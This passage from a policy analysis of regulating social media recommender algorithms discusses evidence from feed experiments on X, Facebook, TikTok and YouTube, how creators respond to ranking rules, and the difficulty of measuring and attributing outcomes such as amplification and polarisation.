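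People who spend less time on a regulated platform may spend more time on others. In an invented example, someone spends 60 minutes a day on a platform where uncivil posts take up 10% of her viewing time, or 6 minutes. A new rule lowers the share to 6%, but she finds the feed duller and moves 20 of her minutes to an app where the share is 18%. She now sees 2.4 minutes of incivility on the first platform and 3.6 on the second, so her total exposure hasn't changed, even though the regulated platform can report a 40% fall in its uncivil share. If she had spent those 20 minutes offline instead, her exposure would have fallen by 60%, more than the share did. A regulator that only has data from the first platform can't tell these cases apart.

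### Why switching the algorithm off may not undo its effects

The Meta study tested what happens when people lose an algorithm they have used for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both losing an algorithm and gaining one. In the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, the researchers paid 4,965 active American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, assigned at random. They knew which feed each person had used before, so they could compare people who switched with people who kept the same feed.

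| Change compared with users who kept their feed, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

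All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off are. Sample size doesn't explain the difference, since the switching-off comparison was the larger one, with 3,759 people compared with 1,206. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

The algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones and showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did. People who started using it began to follow conservative activists. Because of those follows, a chronological feed would have shown them about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than it showed people who had used the chronological feed throughout. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts.

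This probably explains part of the difference. If someone follows 40 accounts and then adds ten activists whom the algorithm suggested, and all 50 post equally often, the activists will supply a fifth of a chronological feed. Those follows remain when the user switches the algorithm off. But the researchers did not assign the follows at random, so they can't prove that these caused the lasting difference in views. Participants had also chosen their original feeds themselves. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but the two groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured, such as how much they like to be in control.

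In the earlier notation, u depends on past rules as well as the current one. If a legislature repeals a bad ranking rule, much of the outcome may therefore remain. To restore the old feeds, the platform would have to delete accounts that people had decided to follow, which conflicts with the premise that a free society may not dictate what its members read. The finding also weakens a common inference from the Meta study, because switching an algorithm on may have changed attitudes even if switching it off years later does not.

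Luo and colleagues found a different kind of lasting effect. In spring 2022, the Chinese video app ran a campaign to discourage late-night use, for which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app raised the ranking scores of these videos for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 who kept the normal ranking.

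During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the boost ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. The campaign would have looked like a success to a regulator that had required it and checked only exposure, because 18.5% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others.

The researchers think this happened because many viewers liked seeing the celebrities, and the recommender learned from their reactions. Before the campaign, it had rarely shown such videos to some of these people, so it had little data on whether they enjoyed them. Afterwards, it showed them more entertainment, including games and anime, and less news. The viewers were not trying to train the recommender, but it retained what it had learned from their reactions.

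Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is large for a change to at most one of about 400 videos a day. They inferred the model's internal updates from the videos it served, without observing them directly. Users also played a larger share of the videos they received in almost every category. That could mean that the videos suited them better, as the explanation requires, or that the campaign had made them want more short videos. In either case, a change meant to reduce late-night use increased it, and ending the campaign didn't reverse the increase.

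### The settings people leave alone

Some proposals avoid these problems by letting users pick the rule. Before the X experiment, 24% of participants were using the chronological feed and 76% the default algorithmic one. These figures are self-reported and cover only people who used X at least several times a month, so they are a rough guide to other platforms. X offered the choice as a tab, and fewer people may use a setting that is deeper in a menu.

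A setting that only a minority uses has a limited effect on the average. If it saved each person who chose it 20 minutes a day, and 24% chose it, average use would fall by less than five minutes a day. A legal right to switch off personalisation has the same limit, though it may still be worth having for the people who use it. Those people are not typical, so their choices don't represent what a platform's users as a whole would choose. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 63% of those on the chronological feed had a college education, compared with 56% of those on the algorithmic one, and the chronological group used X more often.

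People who leave a setting alone can still shape their feeds. Many more of the TikTok users surveyed by Haupt and colleagues said they did so through what they watched and liked. The two samples come from different platforms, so the comparison is not conclusive, but people may find it easier to react to a video than to state in advance what they want.

Even users who try every control make their choices after the recommender has done most of the selection. It has to generate and rank candidates mostly without asking the user, because there are too many for the user to review. At 400 videos a day, someone would need almost seven years to sample a million. The recommender therefore fills the gaps with data about other people. If a user has liked two detective series, it has to rely on other viewers' behaviour or reviews to decide whether to offer a third. The company decides which of that data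 to use and what counts as success.

Much ordinary shopping also involves choosing from options that others have set. A supermarket decides what to stock, and governments in rich countries usually require tap water to be safe. But a shopper can normally compare several brands of the same product, while someone who dislikes Facebook's ranking can't get the same friends' posts ranked by a competitor. Middleware, meaning independent software that ranks or filters a platform's content for the user, would provide some of that competition. It would still have to narrow down the content before users saw it, and they might take years to notice a slow harm such as worse sleep or a distorted picture of their opponents.

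This argument applies less to content users want to remove. A person can block an account after seeing one bad post, and such blocks probably helped reduce Elon Musk's reach. It is harder to ask for something the feed has never shown. The late-night viewers on the Chinese app, for example, couldn't request videos they didn't yet know they would like.

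## How creators change the result

A recommender can only show posts that someone has made. If a platform raises the weight on posts about local government, it can immediately show more of the ones it already has, but creators decide whether to make new ones by comparing the work a post takes with the views they expect it to bring. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz imagine an "omnipotent" recommender that could move every creator to whatever topic served users best. They write that no real recommender can do this, because creators have their own skills, interests and costs. But they think a recommender might one day generate some of its content itself, which would remove part of the problem.

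The third premise of the argument against guaranteed outcomes is that creators respond to the ranking rule. Engineers often leave these responses out. According to Dean and colleagues, most simulators used to develop recommenders treat the available content as fixed.

### Creators as competitors for views

Game theorists model creators as competitors for limited attention. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018), each creator picks one item from a short list and earns one unit whenever the recommender displays it. One of the paper's examples has two creators, A and B, and three users. Each number is how much an item would satisfy a user.

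| Item | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first option | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A's second option | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B's only option | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The recommender shows each user the better match of the two items. If A makes the second option, A reaches only user 3, and the users' satisfaction adds up to 2.6. If A makes the first option, A reaches users 2 and 3, but total satisfaction falls to 2.0. A therefore earns twice as much from the first option, even though it serves users worse. The recommender gives everyone the best available match in both cases, so the loss comes entirely from A's choice.

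Creators may also keep switching topics indefinitely. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz give another example in which three topics beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Whichever topics two creators have picked, at least one of them gains by switching. The researchers prove that no recommender that always displays something can both meet a few basic fairness conditions, such as favouring the best match, and guarantee that every such game has an equilibrium in which each creator sticks to one item.

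Their solution is a rule that divides displays according to how much each creator adds to a user's satisfaction, and sometimes displays nothing. Suppose the satisfaction levels in the circular example are 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Two creators on different topics then each get an average of one display in total from the three users. If one copied the other's topic, each would get only 0.6, so they keep different topics. But a third of the slots remain empty. That may be acceptable for advertisements, the paper's main example, but is harder to imagine in a video feed.

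Real creators have far more than three options. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) models creators who can aim an item at any point in the space of tastes that a recommender uses to match items with users. It assumes that the recommender and the users' tastes stay fixed, and that creators know both, care only about exposure and can place their items exactly. Hron and colleagues call exact placement perhaps the least realistic assumption, although popular YouTubers have detailed audience statistics and a strong financial reason to experiment. The game always has an equilibrium if creators can vary their items at random in fixed proportions, but it may not have one if each creator must stick to a single item.

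Whether creators specialise depends partly on how strictly the recommender favours the best match. In the model,

chance of appearing = e^(match/τ) ÷ the sum of e^(match/τ) for all competing items

where τ, the "temperature", sets how loose the ranking is. Near zero, the best match gets almost all the views. At a very high temperature, every item has nearly the same chance.

Suppose half of a platform's users like chess and half like football. One creator makes chess videos, which have a match score of 1 for chess fans and 0 for football fans. Two others make general sports-and-games videos, which have a match score of 0.7 for everyone.

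| Ranking | Chess specialist's share of views | Each generalist's share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (τ near 0) | 50% | 25% |
| Loose (τ = 1) | 30% | 35% |

Strict ranking gives the generalists a reason to specialise, while loose ranking gives the specialist a reason to become a third generalist and get 33%. In this model, enough randomness in the ranking leads creators to make broadly appealing content. Engineers often add randomness to give unfamiliar items a chance, and a regulator might require more of it to increase variety, but the result could be less variety. Hron and colleagues also found that variety depended strongly on randomness when they computed what creators would make for recommenders trained on real film ratings and music listening.

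Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, add the cost of production. Their recommender always shows the best match, and creators choose both genre and quality. No creator can settle on one fixed item, because whenever two creators tie, either can win by improving its item slightly. However, an equilibrium always exists in which all creators choose their items at random from the same distribution of genres and qualities.

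That range may contain one genre or many, depending on how steeply costs rise. Suppose an item's cost is its quality raised to the power β, and there are two equally large groups of users whose tastes don't overlap. An item that serves both groups as well as a specialised item serves one then costs 2^(β/2) times as much. At β = 2 it costs twice as much and reaches twice as many people, but at β = 3 it costs 2.8 times as much, so creators specialise. If the groups' tastes overlap, specialising starts at a higher β, 2/(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two groups' tastes. This threshold is 4 at 60 degrees and doesn't depend on the number of creators.

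A regulator can change how strictly a platform ranks posts, but a ranking rule doesn't set creators' costs, which an outsider would struggle even to observe. Ranking can still affect how much creators are willing to spend. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) considers a platform that shows only posts above a minimum quality. Some viewers receive posts that aren't worth their attention, but by adding to the audience they give creators a reason to make better posts, which keener viewers enjoy. A rule that stopped the platform from showing those posts to less keen viewers could therefore lower the quality of the posts that keener viewers see.

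In practice, creators often have to guess how the ranking works. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) reviews research in which some creators believed that algorithms favoured provocative posts, or even toxic comments, and some changed what they made as a result. Such beliefs can have this effect even when they are false, so removing a reward for provocation may do little until creators notice that it has gone.

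### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented case of creators responding to a new ranking rule began in January 2018, when Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to improve users' well-being, and he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually stop using the service.

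Facebook measured the change with a points system. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30. Facebook also applied multipliers based on the relationship between the people involved, but a furious comment from a stranger could still earn points. Time on the platform fell as predicted, and comments declined more slowly.

That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care were struggling. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

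One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that, by its estimate, the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers they tried to avoid harsh attacks, but "you use what works." Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

Most of this is testimony from people with a reason to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour. Other evidence is hard to link to the ranking. Insults and threats on public Spanish pages about politics and social issues rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began before the new ranking, just after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. Party posts in several European countries also became more negative between the 2014 and 2019 European elections,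 but much else changed in those years. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Still, parties in different countries described the same incentive, and Facebook's own data scientists concluded that heavy weighting of reshares was making angry voices louder.

In the United States, local Republican parties' posts got twice as many shares as local Democratic parties' posts in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. The researchers who found this said only that it "seems possible" that Facebook's ranking was the cause, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. Ranking could have had this effect without creators changing anything. Shaw, in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, argues that the 2018 update increased misinformation and polarisation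 in news engagement by connecting people more with others like themselves, which affected the articles they chose to share. In the earlier notation, Shaw's explanation works through u and Peretti's through c, and we can't tell from the total effect on the feed how much each contributed.

### Evidence from news sites and experiments

In December 2017, a month before the better-known announcement, Facebook began demoting "engagement bait", meaning posts that beg for likes, votes or shares. Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, looked for effects on 136 news sites by comparing visits from Facebook with visits from Twitter, which hadn't changed its algorithm. Facebook referrals fell by about 14% relative to Twitter's, though the estimate is only weakly significant. The loss was concentrated in the most recently founded quarter of sites, where it was about 37%.

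Sites that were good at search engine optimisation, or making pages rank well on Google, seem to have recovered by January, while the others did not. Chiou and Tucker suggest that the skilled sites had either replaced the bait with something equally effective or found a way to game the new rule. If so, the demotion did the most lasting harm to the publishers least able to adapt, whether or not their articles were worse.

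Chiou and Tucker found no measurable effect from the change that favoured friends and family. This seems to conflict with the Wall Street Journal's figures, which show traffic falling by 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site for local forums. But those figures cover only a few sites over six months and have no comparison group, while Chiou and Tucker's data stop in March 2018. Their standard error is also large enough that the average site's referrals could have changed by anything from a 19% fall to a 14% rise. Even if referrals held steady, publishers could have changed what they made, because a site could have kept its audience by posting angrier stories.

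Facebook later demoted news and political content more generally. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) collected over five million posts from 40 news organisations, along with posts from 21 non-news pages, and concluded that news had become less visible. News organisations have fewer ways around such a rule than around one against begging for likes, because they can't easily stop publishing news.

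Platforms could learn more from experiments, but ordinary A/B tests are badly suited to creators. According to Hron and colleagues, this is because companies can't easily put creators into separate groups and creators often take time to adapt. If a platform tests a new ranking on 1% of viewers, a YouTuber still makes videos for the other 99%.

The video platform Kwai, which has over 100 million users and over 10 million creators, tested a different design, described in *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025), in which it assigned creators as well as users to versions of the recommender. It reserved 2% of exposure for a system that finds viewers for creators, giving each new item up to 200 viewers. The engineers could see fairly quickly whether more items went on to reach a wider audience, but they used a longer experiment to measure how many creators remained active.

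On another large video-sharing platform, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues stopped the recommender from showing some highly popular creators to a random group of users. Their results suggest that recommending by popularity increases viewing but can reduce how much content users create. A company that tests a rule only by how much people watch would miss the reduction.

### Choosing a weight when creators respond

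An invented example shows how far a regulator can miss its target by ignoring creators. A platform has 100 creators, who each make one post, either civic or sensational. It divides 1,000 views among the posts in proportion to their weights, which are w for a civic post and 1 for a sensational one. A civic post takes more work, perhaps a morning at the town hall, and a creator needs 4 extra views to make up for it.

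If n creators make civic posts, each civic post gets 1,000w/(100 + n(w − 1)) views, and each sensational post gets 1,000/(100 + n(w − 1)). Creators switch until the difference just covers the extra cost:

1,000(w − 1)/(100 + n(w − 1)) = 4, so n = 250 − 100/(w − 1)

where n can't go below 0 or above 100. At w = 1.5, n is 50. Each civic post gets 12 views and each sensational post gets 8, so nobody gains by switching. Civic posts have 60% of all views.

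A regulator wants civic posts to get 70% of views. A weight of about 1.53 leads to 61 civic creators and 71% of views. The regulator needs to raise the weight by only 0.03 to get there, because most of the increase comes from creators switching to civic posts. If the creators stayed half civic and half sensational, the regulator would need a weight of 2.33, but at that weight every creator switches and the civic share rises to 100%.

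Even a regulator who allows for this has to know the creators' costs. If a civic post really costs creators 5 views' worth more than another post, the number of civic creators is n = 200 − 100/(w − 1), where w is the weight on civic posts. The regulator's chosen weight of 1.53 then leaves only 11 civic creators.

| Weight on civic posts | Civic share of views if the extra cost is 4 | Civic share of views if the extra cost is 5 |
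|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 60% | 0% |
| 1.53 | 71% | 16% |
| 1.60 | 89% | 44% |
| 1.70 | 100% | 69% |
| 2.33 | 100% | 100% |

The example exaggerates the danger by giving all creators the same costs, so that they are all on the verge of switching at once. Some real creators would cover the council at a loss and others wouldn't cover it at any weight, so a small change would normally lead fewer of them to switch. But a regulator who works from today's posts would still make the basic mistake of leaving out everyone who would switch.

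### Correcting the weight instead of fixing it

A regulator who can observe the civic share can search for the right weight by trial and error without knowing the costs, as with the bored viewer's watch time. After a weight of 1.53 produces a civic share of 16%, the regulator can raise the weight to 1.60 and get 44%, then to 1.65 for 59%, then to 1.70 for 69%.

Software can make such corrections far more often than an official can. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a rule that adds a boost to a post's ordinary score whenever its group has fallen behind an exposure target:

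adjusted score = ordinary score + gain × shortfall

Suppose civic posts should get 7,000 views over ten days. By the halfway point they should have had 3,500, but they have had only 3,000. With a gain of 0.0002, each civic post's score rises by 0.0002 × 500 = 0.1. The boost shrinks to zero as the posts catch up. Because the target covers ten days, the platform can show more civic posts on the day of a council vote and fewer during a cup final, which serves users better than meeting the same quota every hour.

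In effect, the law then fixes the share and lets the weight vary. In the invented example, if civic posts always get 700 of the 1,000 views, creators settle at about 60 civic posts when the extra cost is 4 and about 58 when it is 5. The wrong guess about costs that made a fixed weight miss by more than 50 percentage points now changes the number of civic creators by two or three. The adjustment may be rough at first, since 11 civic creators would begin with about 64 views each while the others had 3 or 4, but that gap would attract more creators to civic posts.

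Creators' responses are a strong objection to a statute that specifies a ranking weight, but a much weaker one to a statute that specifies a share of exposure. That share still measures only exposure, not what people learn about, for example, the town council.

De Pasquale and colleagues used deliberately simple simulations, and they caution that the field has few validated models of how people respond and little data that follow them over time. The fast rule can meet an exposure target, but someone still has to choose a good target, and its effects on creators may take months to appear. In one of their examples, a creator whose work suits 10 of 210 users gets less than 5% of recommendations and is likely to quit, because creators there need about 10% to stay. If the creator quits, the best match score available to those 10 users drops from 0.9 to 0.2. Raising the exposure target afterward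 may not bring the creator back.

### Slow data, fake labels and moving measures

A good correction can look like a failure at first because creators take time to switch. In the example with the higher cost, raising the weight from 1.53 to 1.70 will eventually raise the civic share from 16% to 69%, but only to 18% before any creator has switched. A regulator who checks after a week would conclude that the weight must be much higher, even though any weight above 2 would turn every creator civic. An A/B test on a small fraction of viewers would give the same misleading 18%.

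At Facebook, the process took years. The new ranking arrived in January 2018, Peretti complained that autumn, and the report on the Polish parties is from April 2019. The company didn't reduce the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares until spring 2020, and then only for civic and health content in a few countries. Slow data were only part of the reason, because a correction also needs the support of the person in charge. Hagey and Horwitz report that when staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg said he was open to testing the idea but wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced the interactions the company was counting.

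Fake civic posts are harder to deal with when they take little effort, because they make the regulator's measurement wrong. Suppose a creator can make a sensational post pass as civic by adding a picture of the town hall, which takes effort worth 1 view. Nobody will then make a real civic post, which takes effort worth 4. At a weight of 1.53, all 100 creators make fakes, so the measured civic share is 100% and the true share is zero. A regulator who trusts the measurement will lower the weight, and software that holds the measured share at 70% will fill it with fakes. Publishing exactly how the platform recognises a civic post would make faking easier.

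X pays creators according to how many times paying subscribers see their posts. Some creators have learned to put "BREAKING" on everything. Anyone can type the word, and it had been useful to readers only because most posts didn't carry it. Social Media Today reports that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced a permanent deduction from the earnings of people who do this habitually. X cut payouts for clickbait in April 2026 but left the posts up. TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) points out that the company was penalising behaviour its own programme had helped reward.

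Penalties can work if they make faking more expensive than honest work. In the invented example, a one-in-ten chance of losing 40 views' worth of income would raise the average cost of a fake from 1 to 5, above the 4 that an honest civic post costs. But the platform must be able to tell fake posts from honest ones. Techpoint Africa reported that in February 2026, X's AI system, Grok, flagged nearly 80% of Nigerian creators for manipulating engagement, and X froze payouts. A check that also catches honest creators raises the cost of honest posts too, so fewer people will make them.

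Platforms and regulators can respond to gaming by changing what they count, but that makes it harder to tell whether anything has improved. X more than doubled its pool of money for creators in January 2026 and changed how they earn it, PPC Land (2026) reports. In March, after creators protested, Musk paused a plan to base payouts on a creator's local audience, and the clickbait cuts followed three weeks later. A comparison of what creators posted in January and May would therefore mix responses to several different rules.

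The same can happen to a public target. Suppose civic posts get 69% of views at a weight of 1.70, and the regulator tightens the definition so that 10 of the 57 civic creators no longer count. If the platform keeps boosting their posts, the reported share drops to 57% even though people post and watch the same things as before. A regulator who mistook this for a real decline would raise the weight and overshoot the target. Publishing the share under both definitions for a few months would show the cause, but the old figure would still include the posts that the new definition was meant to exclude.

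## Whether an outcome can be measured and attributed

Once someone has defined "civic post", a regulator can count the views such posts get, but can't tell from the count how much of that exposure the ranking rule caused. That requires comparing the feed with what people would have seen under another rule, which usually nobody has observed. The fourth premise of the argument against guaranteed outcomes is that regulators can't make such comparisons well enough to choose a rule or to say who caused a missed target.

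### Amplification compared with what?

Critics often accuse platforms of "amplifying" hostile posts, meaning that the posts get more exposure than they would in some baseline feed. The size of the effect, and even its direction, depends on the baseline. If the first ten posts in a user's ranked feed include three hostile political ones, the ranking has amplified such posts compared with a baseline that would show fewer than three, but reduced their exposure compared with one that would show more.

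| Baseline | Hostile posts in the first ten | The ranked feed's three, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological: the newest posts from accounts she follows | 5 | 40% fewer |
| Random: any of the day's posts on the platform | 1 on average | Three times as many |
| Popularity: the day's most viewed posts | 3 | The same |

She follows two activists who post all day, so they would fill half of a chronological feed. Only one in ten posts on the platform is hostile, but hostile posts draw more views than most. All three comparisons are correct. Even "random" is ambiguous, because a random draw from only the accounts she follows would include about five hostile posts instead of one.

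In the slides for the talk *Three Challenges for Recommender Regulation*, Stray (2022) makes the same point about a bill in the US Congress. The bill would have let platforms keep their immunity from liability if they sorted posts alphabetically, randomly, or by time, user ratings or number of views. Stray argues that none of these methods is neutral. Chronological order favours frequent posters, and sorting by popularity can bury better items, depending on how much effort users need to explore the alternatives.

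Twitter had a natural baseline because, when it began to personalise its timeline in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on the old chronological one. Researchers could divide a tweet's reach in the personalised group by its reach in the chronological group. If a politician's tweets reached 6% of the first group and 3% of the second, the amplification ratio would be 2. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarises a study by Twitter staff and academics that used this approach with about two million users. The study found that the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups.

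But the 1% of users with chronological feeds were reading tweets by people who wrote for an audience that mostly had algorithmic feeds. If the algorithm had led authors to write angrier tweets, both groups would have seen them, and the ratio would not have shown the change. Stray also points out that a chronological baseline makes no sense for YouTube or Spotify, where hardly anyone wants the newest upload.

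*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes feeds that show each opinion in proportion to the share of users who hold it, which could serve as another baseline. If a fifth of users held the opinions in the hostile posts, such a feed would show two of these posts in every ten, so the ranked feed's three would be 50% too many. This baseline rests on an idea of fair representation, not on what would happen without an algorithm.

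A law against amplification therefore has to specify a baseline, and that choice partly decides which platforms break the law. A regulator who only wants people to see fewer hostile posts has an easier task, because they can compare the current ranking rule with the proposed one, and neither has to be neutral.

### Separating the algorithm from the user's history

Outside auditors often use automated test accounts, known as sock puppets, which watch or like certain videos while software records the recommendations. Suppose a test account or a real user gets almost nothing but dog videos. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* that the same recommendations could come from a narrow algorithm or from one responding well to someone who ignores everything except dogs.

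A recommendation can be written as A(D, τ), where A is the algorithm, D is the training data about all users, and τ is this user's own history. An auditor who looks only at the result can't tell which of the three was responsible. A counterfactual audit changes one of them and keeps the others fixed. The auditor first decides which changes to allow, such as replacing up to five of the user's past ratings, then chooses a result to watch, such as the next recommendation, and a way to measure how much it changes.

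One such measure is the highest chance a user can give herself of receiving a particular item by changing a limited part of her history. If a job seeker edits her profile and searches for nursing posts, and the site still never recommends one, she has little control over what she sees. Another measure is stability, which is low if her recommendations can change a lot when a few other people change their behaviour. Replacing one husky video with another is a very small change, while replacing it with a political video is a large one. If stability is low, a small, organised group could change what strangers see.

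Auditors outside the company can carry out only part of this programme. They can give two test accounts different histories, but they can't remove a thousand real users from the training data and have the company retrain the model.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans to choose 93 people who watched a lot of far-right content and 32 centrists. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed the recommendations: one always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar and one picked at random from the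 homepage.

The researchers took the average partisanship of the videos the real person watched and subtracted the average for the videos that an account reached through recommendations. The difference was positive for all three kinds of recommendation, and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. It would have been negative if the recommender had been pulling people towards extremes. In a second test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but they lasted longer on the homepage, especially after a long far-right history.

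This is good evidence that YouTube was not moving the average viewer to the right in 2021 and 2022, but weaker evidence that the recommender made no difference to partisan viewers. Suppose three of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right. An account that picks at random picks one of them 10% of the time, while a viewer who wants such videos picks one every time. The method attributes the whole gap to her preference, although YouTube had put those videos in her sidebar.

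*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) emphasises that a user's history depends partly on the algorithm. Earlier recommendations may have given her the tastes that an audit treats as her own. The paper proposes estimating her tastes when she first arrived, then simulating how they would have developed under another policy. The result is only as good as the model of how people change, and nobody can check it against what would actually have happened to her.

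Audits also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) used about nine person-months of work to repeat earlier audits and found that the situation had changed significantly in three years. TikTok's data on the test accounts also suggested that the recommender may not have used some of the accounts' deliberate actions, which would make the accounts poor stand-ins for people. The paper recommends repeating the same tests regularly, partly because a single audit can't show whether a change came from the algorithm or from the videos available.

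### Experiments that changed the order of posts

Experiments avoid much of this difficulty, because random assignment gives the two groups similar histories and tastes on average. Comparing the same person's responses to different feeds also works, as in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of them in random order.

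The table gives each difference as a number of standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean the average tweet in the ranked timeline was angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological one.

| What participants rated | Ranked timeline compared with the chronological one |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
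| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's or the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The ranking showed people angrier political tweets than they would have seen from the accounts they followed, and they valued those tweets less. Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked one, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. It had fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without the loss of tweets from the other side. The study used only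 about twenty tweets per person. Participants also reported their feelings straight after reading each tweet, so the study can't show whether those feelings lasted.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on real X feeds during the 2024 American election campaign. The study was first released in 2024 as *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that reordered posts as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence, and counted it as hostile if it showed at least four. After three days of normal use, the extension spent seven days moving hostile posts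 down for some participants and adding more of them for others. Two control groups kept their usual feeds.

Moving hostile posts down the feed cut people's exposure to them by 91%, and moving them up raised it by 23%. Compared with their control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each effect to about three years of change in American attitudes. The estimates are imprecise, since the first could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so the study can't show how long the effects lasted. But the two changes had opposite effects, which is what a regulator needs to know to choose the direction of the next adjustment.

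The largest and longest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Three of the five were chosen through a competition among researchers. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a browser extension applied either one of the new rankings or the normal one to the feeds of 9,386 people. Two of the new rankings favoured posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of them also moved insults and outrage down. A third showed posts that break political stereotypes, a fourth showed political posts likely to appeal to both parties, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

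The five new rankings lowered an index of hostility between parties by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. People's ratings of their own party and the other party moved 1.5 degrees closer together on the same kind of scale. All five estimates were in the same direction, but only those for the ranking that added news and the ranking that moved insults down were statistically significant on their own. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. The researchers found no effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other side, knowledge of the news or well-being. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

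The last survey took place in January 2025, while the new rankings were still running. Stray and colleagues think users had finished adjusting by then, because industry experience suggests this takes about three months. They didn't follow people after the extension stopped.

### What the small effects mean for a regulator

A simple comparison between two groups would need about 21,500 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, compared with about 270 for an effect of 0.24. Stray and colleagues managed with fewer because they also surveyed people beforehand and pooled five rankings. A public agency would struggle to recruit tens of thousands of volunteers for each proposed rule, but a platform with 100 million users could survey that many from a random 1% of them. In this respect the fourth premise is mostly about access. Platforms could measure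 many of these effects, and a regulator could too if the law made platforms run the experiments.

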